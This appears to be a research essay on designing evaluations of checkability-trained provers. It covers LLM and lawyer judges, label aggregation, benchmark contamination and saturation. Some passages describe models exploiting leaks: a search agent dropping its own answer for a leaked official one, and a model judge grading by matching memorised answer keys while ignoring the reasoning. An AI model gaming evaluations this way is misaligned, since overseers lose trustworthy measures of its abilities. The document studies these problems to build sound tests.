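Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, traced disagreement among examiners mainly to one question. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council each marked the same 15 answers to three mock bar-exam questions from 0 to 10, using the official grading rules and a model answer. Their overall agreement was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two graders. Agreement was 0.75 on two of the questions and −0.34, worse than chance, on the third.

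The disagreement came from three answers to a question about a company's liability to outsiders. All three examiners agreed that the answers reached the right conclusion, but none of the answers named Section 1023/1, a good-faith exception that the model answer treats as decisive. The grading rules allow 0 to 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning. They don't specify which range applies when a decisive section is missing. Examiner A gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8.

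Akarajaradwong and colleagues regard both readings as legitimate. That seems plausible, but the evidence for the strict reading comes from a single examiner, A, who was also slightly stricter on the other answers. The sample is also tiny, and the 95% interval for the alpha of 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71. A larger panel would show whether A's reading reflects a school of thought or A is only a severe marker.

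The researchers gave 26 language models the same materials, and none consistently graded in line with A's view. The average scores from 22 of them were in or near the range that B and C used. The small model GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks because the conclusion was right, even though its comments described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete. A researcher who replaced the examiners with models would get consistent labels but would not learn that experts disagree about the grades.

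Model graders may also be less reliable on answers written by models, and models write all the answers in a transfer test. Fan and colleagues found that a panel of models came closer to the average of two experts than the third expert did on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. That is a modest achievement, since a grader who stays near the middle will often beat individuals with strong views. Using a similar test, Nagl and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for three of five reviewers on solutions written by people, but for none on solutions written by models. The other five models they tried also did worse on model-written solutions. The samples were small, but until someone collects larger ones, human lawyers should label the answers.

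### Turning disputed verdicts into labels

The labels depend heavily on how the researchers combine the examiners' verdicts, as the Thai scores can show. If 5 out of 10 is a pass, in line with the exam's usual requirement of half marks, examiners A and B agree on 12 of the 15 answers, again 80%, with a kappa of 0.55.

| Source of the label | Pass | Fail | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A alone | 9 | 6 | 0 |
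| Examiner C alone | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority of the three | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Unanimous verdicts only | 9 | 1 | 5 |

Majority voting is simple and transparent, and it corrects an occasional slip by one grader. With these scores, it gives the same labels as Examiner B alone. But it treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous verdict. A judge who rejected the answers that omit Section 1023/1 would lose credit three times for agreeing with a qualified examiner.

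Discussion can reveal that someone misread the facts or overlooked a sentence, which a vote can't. For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), annotators discussed disputed paragraphs of court opinions in depth, revised their instructions and used the label they reached afterwards. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) tells annotators to work independently first, then discuss routine differences among themselves and refer conceptual ones to an expert. But the most senior or most stubborn person may get their way in a discussion, and agreement reached this way is weak evidence of how another lawyer would vote. Akarajaradwong and colleagues didn't let their examiners agree on standards beforehand, because that would have removed the disagreement they wanted to study.

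An arbiter saves time but makes the disputed labels depend heavily on one person's judgment. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), on decisions by Czech courts, used an arbiter for every disagreement and also published all the original labels, so other researchers can see what the arbiter overruled. Researchers can separate slips from real differences of opinion by having each lawyer grade some answers twice, as *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* did with its annotators. A label is noisy if the lawyer contradicts their own earlier verdict. If two lawyers each repeat their verdicts and still disagree, grading more carefully won't resolve the disagreement.

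A statistical model can weight graders by their reliability. If graders err independently, grader $g$ is right with probability $a_g$, and correct and wrong answers are equally common, each verdict should count with weight

$$w_g=\log\frac{a_g}{1-a_g}.$$

A grader who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, while two who are right 70% of the time get 0.85 each, so the better grader should outvote the other two together. This weighting is useful when some graders are careless. But without an answer key, the model estimates reliability largely from how often graders agree with each other. Examiner A agreed with the others least often, so would get the least weight. Because the model assumes that every answer has one true label, it treats graders who disagree on principle the same way as graders who make mistakes.

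Dropping disputed answers gives the cleanest labels, but in the Thai data it removes a third of the answers and leaves only one that fails. The estimate of how well a judge rejects bad answers would then depend on a single essay. More importantly, it removes the questions most like those for which people want oversight, since people need little help judging an answer that every lawyer would pass.

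Dropping disputed answers could also favour one of the provers. Suppose checkability training made a prover's legal answers vaguer, so that lawyers disagreed about more of them. Dropping those answers would leave only the prover's clearest work and make the prover seem more legible than it was. If lawyers disagree about any prover's answer to a question, the researchers should drop that question for every prover. They should also report how many of each prover's answers were disputed.

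The remaining option is to score the judge against the spread of opinion. If $p_i$ is the share of lawyers who accept answer $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 when the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, balanced accuracy becomes

$$B=\frac12\left[\frac{\sum_i p_i v_i}{\sum_i p_i}+\frac{\sum_i(1-p_i)(1-v_i)}{\sum_i(1-p_i)}\right].$$

This keeps every question and gives partial credit for siding with a minority, but no judge can reach 100%. With the Thai verdicts, a judge who always followed the majority would score 82%. The best possible score is 89%, which a judge could get only by rejecting every answer that any examiner failed. The best possible score has to be similar for all the provers, or a difference in it could be mistaken for a difference in legibility.

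Estimating the spread well takes many lawyers. If two-thirds of all lawyers would accept an answer, the share in a panel of three has a standard error of 27 percentage points, and the share in a panel of ten has one of 15. Courts with several judges publish votes that could be a cheaper source of data. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) studies such votes for predicting the outcomes of cases, but a judge's vote on a case doesn't show whether the judge would accept a model's analysis of it.

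Majority labels are probably adequate for the main result if the researchers keep the individual verdicts and report unanimous and disputed answers separately. If checkability training helps only on unanimous answers, it may still be useful for catching plain errors in legal work. If judges score better on disputed answers when graded against majority labels, the researchers should check whether the judges have only become more willing to side with the majority.

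### What an outsider can check in a short answer

An invented case shows where a reader without legal training would need help. A company has replaced its director, and the official gazette published the change on Monday. On Wednesday the former director orders 20 refrigerators in the company's name. The seller's manager had heard a rumour that he had left. The prover writes:

*The company must pay. Under Section 10, a change of director binds outsiders once the gazette has published it. Section 11 makes an exception for outsiders who act in good faith. In Baker v Northern Supply, the court held that hearing a rumour does not amount to knowledge. The seller had heard only a rumour and therefore acted in good faith.*

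| What the reader has to check | Can an outsider do it? |
|---|---|
| The dates and the rumour match the question | Yes, from the question alone |
| Sections 10 and 11 exist and say this | Yes, with the statute |
| The case exists and the court held this | Mostly, with a legal database and some patience |
| No other section or later case changes the result | Rarely, without knowing where to look |
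| The rumour in this case is enough like the one in *Baker* | No, and lawyers may differ |

Four altered versions of the answer would test these checks. The first cites a case that doesn't exist, which a search would reveal. The second omits "in good faith" from the rule, which a reader can catch by comparing the answer with the statute. The third omits a later decision that overruled *Baker*. The fourth treats *Baker* as decisive, even though the rumour in that case came from a stranger and the rumour in this one came from the company's own accountant. The outsider could confirm every sentence in the last two and still accept a bad answer.

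Checking legal authorities is worthwhile even if it settles only part of the question. Magesh and Surani (2024) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although some providers had advertised such tools as free of invented citations. But supplying the right law doesn't ensure a model applies it well. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts complained of missing or wrong statutes in 11 of 32 answers, and in 6 of 36 once the models received the relevant statutes. The share of answers criticised for weak application to the facts hardly fell, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36.

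Practising lawyers also begin with checks that an outsider could copy. One lawyer interviewed for *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) compares each sentence of an answer with the relevant part of the contract. Another searches the contract for key words to see whether the answer has missed anything. This search works because the contract contains everything relevant, whereas in the refrigerator case the missing decision could be anywhere in the law reports.

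Good presentation can hide this kind of gap. Nagl and colleagues found that weaker models often wrote well-structured solutions that argued from the wrong legal provisions. An outsider could look up those provisions, find that they exist and accept the solution. Models can make the same mistake when grading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded model-written answers to a Polish professional exam and rated their use of legal provisions and flow of logic far higher than the examining committee did.

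Checkability training on arithmetic might teach a prover to quote the section it relies on and to match each condition with a fact, which would help with the first three rows of the table. It gives no practice at admitting that a step is arguable. A better answer might say that *Baker* probably covers the rumour but that a court could decide otherwise, and lawyers who disagree about the outcome might still agree that this answer is sound. The researchers could find out which parts of legal checking improve by giving half the judges the statute and a case database, then reporting how often judges in each group catch each of the four planted errors.

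## Leaked questions, and questions that models already answer

GPQA has been public since 2023, so the provers and any model acting as judge may have seen its questions before the test. This exposure, called contamination, can also happen during a test if a model or a person looks up the answer. The best models also now answer almost every Diamond question correctly, whether or not they have seen it, so they produce very few wrong solutions to judge.

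### What a known answer does to the scores

A prover may have trained on the questions and the answer key. Suppose it can solve 60% of the questions and remembers the answers to half of the others. It scores 80%, but in a quarter of its correct solutions the reasoning is made up to fit a remembered answer. If judges accept 70% of its sound solutions and 40% of all its other solutions, they accept 62.5% of the solutions whose answers match the key. The judges' balanced accuracy falls from 65% to about 61%, although the prover's accuracy has risen by 20 points and its writing hasn't changed.

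The error can also go the other way. GPQA's question writers supplied explanations with their answers, and a prover that had memorised one could recite it. Judges would then credit the prover for a specialist's explanation. Using both a correct and a wrong solution to each question limits both errors, because it excludes questions whose answers a prover always remembers.

Answers can also come from a web search during the test. Provers don't need web access, so the experimenter can switch it off. Human judges are harder to control because checking a chemistry answer normally involves looking things up, and a judge who pastes the question into a search engine may find the answer key. Giving judges a fixed library of textbooks instead would let them look up facts, such as where the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA, without leading them to the question.

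The starting model may also have already had checkability training in the held-out field. Its developer may have rewarded clear, step-by-step science answers after pretraining. The checkability-trained prover's clear chemistry answers might then come only from that earlier training, so they couldn't be attributed to the training on mathematics. With a closed model, outsiders usually can't rule this out. Chemistry textbooks in the pretraining data are harmless, since legibility transfer requires only that the model had no checkability training in chemistry, and all three provers were trained on the same textbooks.

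A model judge that has memorized the answer key can grade a solution by checking its last line against the key and ignoring the reasoning. Suppose a judge has memorized the answers to 30% of the questions and grades all of those solutions correctly. If its accuracy on the rest is 65% for one prover's solutions and 72% for the other's, its overall accuracy will be 75.5% and 80.4%, so the gap shrinks from 7 points to 4.9.

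Such a judge can also score higher on the checkability-trained prover's solutions when their reasoning is no easier to check. Suppose it scores 65% for both provers on questions whose answers it doesn't remember. On the questions it does remember, it can find the final answer in 95% of the checkability-trained prover's solutions but in only 75% of the other's, which ramble. If it guesses when it can't find the answer, it scores 97.5% and 87.5% on the remembered questions. Over the whole test, its score is 3 points higher for the checkability-trained prover, only because that prover's final answers are easier to find. Displaying every final answer in the same place would remove this advantage. Testing the judge on final answers alone, without the solutions, would also reveal that it remembers the answer key.

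### Equal and unequal exposure

If all models have had the same exposure to leaked questions, their scores may all be too high while the comparison between them stays roughly fair. Nordfors (2026) makes this point in *The Metanym Game* about a correlation of 0.98, across 12 models, between GPQA Diamond scores and ratings from a new word game. Uniform exposure would raise the GPQA scores without creating such a correlation. But if newer and larger models had seen more of GPQA, that would distort the correlation, and Nordfors concedes that his data can't rule this out.

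The transfer test is partly protected against leaked questions because its provers are copies of one starting model and so share the same initial training data. Comparing one company's checkable model with another company's ordinary one would remove this protection. If only one prover in the example above had memorised answers, the other would look almost 4 points more legible because of that memorisation alone.

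Even equal exposure may affect provers differently, since correctness-only training could make a prover more inclined to rely on a remembered answer. Controlled experiments could measure this. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of several sizes on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of the MATH test set. A similar experiment on science questions, with judges reading the solutions, would be more useful here.

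### A leak that nobody noticed in the scores

GPQA questions leaked into the training data of Soofi S, a German and English model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how this happened. The developers had prepared paraphrased practice questions from the training portions of 25 public test sets. GPQA has no training portion, but its only portion carries the default label "train", so their program took the evaluation questions. Soofi S then trained on reworded versions of them in both languages.

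Over that stage of training, the model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The developers did not notice anything odd, because the rise was gradual and other scores rose too, including a gain of 18.3 points on a programming test. People who inspected the published training data found the leak shortly after release. There was no comparison run without the leaked questions, so how much of the 11-point rise they caused is unknown. A model can evidently train on reworded test questions and still get more than half of the originals wrong.

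The developers have since removed GPQA from their results. They now check each dataset against a list of approved portions and screen training text for strings of words that also appear in test sets. The list would have prevented this leak, but the screening might not have, because reworded questions can evade such filters (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026, *Benchmark Contamination*).

### Answers found by searching

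Leaks during a test are easier to study, because search agents record the pages they retrieve. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents once on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam and four times on GPQA's 448. They counted an attempt as contaminated if the agent retrieved a page with the test's name in its address from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. This happened in about 3.4% of attempts on Humanity's Last Exam and in 1.9% to 4.2% of attempts on GPQA. In one log, the agent calculated an answer but abandoned it after finding the official one.

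When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. At a contamination rate of 3.4%, that changes the total score by about half a point at most. On GPQA, the agents did no better on affected questions than on others, although blocking the site revealed an effect for one agent. GPQA scores hardly changed when the agents had no web access, so the agents probably already knew most of the answers they gave. The count of affected questions misses those with copies only on other sites, and includes those where an agent retrieved a page but didn't use it.

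Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six medical question sets and examined what the pages it found contained. Pages that contained only the question didn't consistently help the agent, but pages that also contained the answer helped a great deal. On MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, the agent's tentative answer was right 8% of the time when it found a page with the answer and 90% of the time one step later. The agent found answers online for about a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set from Indian entrance exams, but for only three of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

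The paper reports inflation of up to 4% on those 149 questions, which is hard to reconcile with three leaked answers. Dropping those three questions lowers the agent's score from 24.8% to 23.3%. The 4% figure seems to come from comparing the full set with the questions for which the agent's searches never found a site likely to host test questions, and those questions may just have been harder.

The same study also tested commercial agents on 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Even a large leak barely affects the score of a model that can already answer nearly all the questions. Valyu's agent, which appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, found none of the MedQA answers but had a leakage rate of 78% on a set built from PubMed abstracts. The fixed library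 for human judges would therefore need to exclude the documents that the question writers used.

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on eight leading models and found no significant differences from the scores that developers had reported or endorsed. For GPT-5, the two scores were 84.5% and 85.7%. This is good evidence that developers didn't exaggerate their scores, but it doesn't rule out leaked questions, because a model that had memorised the answers would reproduce them in both runs.

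### Ways to detect exposure

Makers of test sets often put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find them and exclude them from training. A model that can complete the string has probably seen a file containing it. But the string works only if every copy includes it, and Han and colleagues found copies of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam with the string removed. A paraphrase is even less likely to include it.

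The experimenter can also alter the question. Adding a fourth EcoRI site to the ring of DNA changes the answer from three pieces to four, and a prover that only remembers the original will get it wrong. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before scoring and reporting results on both versions. In graduate science, a specialist would have to recheck every altered question. The comparison would also miss small leaks. If a prover scores about 80% on both versions of the 198 Diamond questions, and its results on the two are correlated at 0.5, the difference has a margin of error of about 5.6 points.

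Statistical detectors look for signs that a model has memorized a question, either in its output or in the probabilities it assigns to words. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several on a model deliberately trained on the test questions. On GPQA, the two detectors that used only the model's generated text ranked an exposed question above an unexposed one just 51% to 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that also used a reference model did so about 86% of the time, but a suitable reference model may not exist. The paper concludes that further reinforcement learning helps make the exposure harder to detect. Checkability training is reinforcement learning, so researchers should test the starting model for leaked questions before they train the provers.

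Light exposure is harder still to detect. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites results on models whose makers deliberately mixed one test set into the training data once and another twice. Every detection method scored within a few points of chance. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the questions. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct, and argues that a negative result means little unless the auditors know how much exposure they could have detected.

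Questions written after a model's knowledge cutoff seem safer than older ones, but the model may still have trained on them. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) compares models on facts from before and after their cutoffs. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) warns that the published cutoff usually refers to pretraining, and that developers may use newer material in later training. Only questions released after the model avoid this risk. New questions also need replacing over time. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp, a test of web research, without web access. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tries to prevent this by regularly swapping in questions about recent events.

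Private questions protect against direct leaks, but Angulo and colleagues argue that they do not prevent four other kinds of contamination. The model may have trained on the document behind a question, seen the outcome it is supposed to predict, trained on similar questions or found the answer during the test. Training on source documents does little harm to a transfer test, for the same reason that training on textbooks does little. Training on similar questions is a bigger problem if it also taught the prover to write checkable science.

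Comparing scores on a public set and a private one can reveal training on similar questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a case involving puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public, compared with a previous record of 7.8%. On a private set of puzzle games, it roughly tied with two rivals and improved much less on its predecessor. The private set's maker thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of this type. The pattern isn't proof, because the two sets differ in other ways, and it doesn't mean that Anthropic trained on the actual questions.

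A small private set can detect only large leaks. For a prover that gets about 62% of questions right, the difference in accuracy between 60 private chemistry questions and the 198 public ones has a margin of error of 14 points.

### Too few mistakes to judge

Saturation would be a problem even if no question had leaked. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, according to Beebom's *Google's Latest Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Is a Benchmark Beast*, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam as "Legacy Evaluations". In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

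A score of 96% leaves about eight wrong answers in 198 questions. Some of those may not be mistakes, since seven Diamond answer keys are doubtful. If judges accept 40% of eight wrong solutions, the margin of error on that rate is about 34 percentage points. Drawing more solutions from the prover has limited benefit, because most of the new mistakes will be on the same questions. At the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, wrong solutions to eight questions are equivalent to at most 27 independent ones, however many are drawn.

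Weaker provers make more mistakes, but they also guess more. The next table uses Nordfors' GPQA Diamond scores for models with separate reasoning turned off, along with OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra. The last column assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random.

| Prover | Accuracy | Questions missed | Right answers that could be luck |
|---|---|---|---|
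| GPT-4o mini | 43.9% | 111 | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 48.5% | 102 | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 76 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.2% | 55 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.8% | 42 | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 8 | 1% |

A model with an accuracy between about 60% and 75% looks like a good compromise. It would make dozens of natural mistakes for the judges to assess, and the seven doubtful answer keys could explain only a small share of them. Most of its right answers would probably reflect some knowledge. The model that Lee and colleagues trained scores about 33% on GPQA, which would be too weak because two-thirds of its right answers could be lucky guesses.

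The drawback is that people most need help checking stronger models, whose mistakes may be subtler. Turning off a strong model's separate reasoning is one way to get more mistakes from it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.8% in Nordfors' test, well below the 94.3% that Beebom reports. But 13 of its 38 failures were responses with no readable answer, which can't be used to test a judge.

Deliberately written errors, like those in GPQA Diamond Plus, provide a wrong solution to nearly every question, however good the prover is. They don't solve the problem of leaks, because the questions are the same public ones. A judge that has memorized the answer key can reject the wrong solution without looking for the error.

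Fresh private questions can address both problems if they are the right difficulty, which is hard to achieve. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a set of 161 tasks about scientific images, comes close. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 103 of them right on all three attempts and failed at least once on the other 58. But the judge would have to interpret the images as well as the text. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a top score of only 12% on tasks from fields that include biology and law. If the score is the share solved, even the best model would supply only about 25 correct solutions to the set's 206 tasks, which is too few. GPQA Diamond has the opposite problem of too few wrong solutions.

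The best value for a first experiment seems to be the public Diamond questions, with human judges and provers that have middling accuracy on those questions. Fresh questions cost more than $600 each at current rates, so they are best saved for repeating a promising result. When researchers use fresh questions, they should run the provers and any model judge on their own computers, because sending a question to a company's server may expose it.
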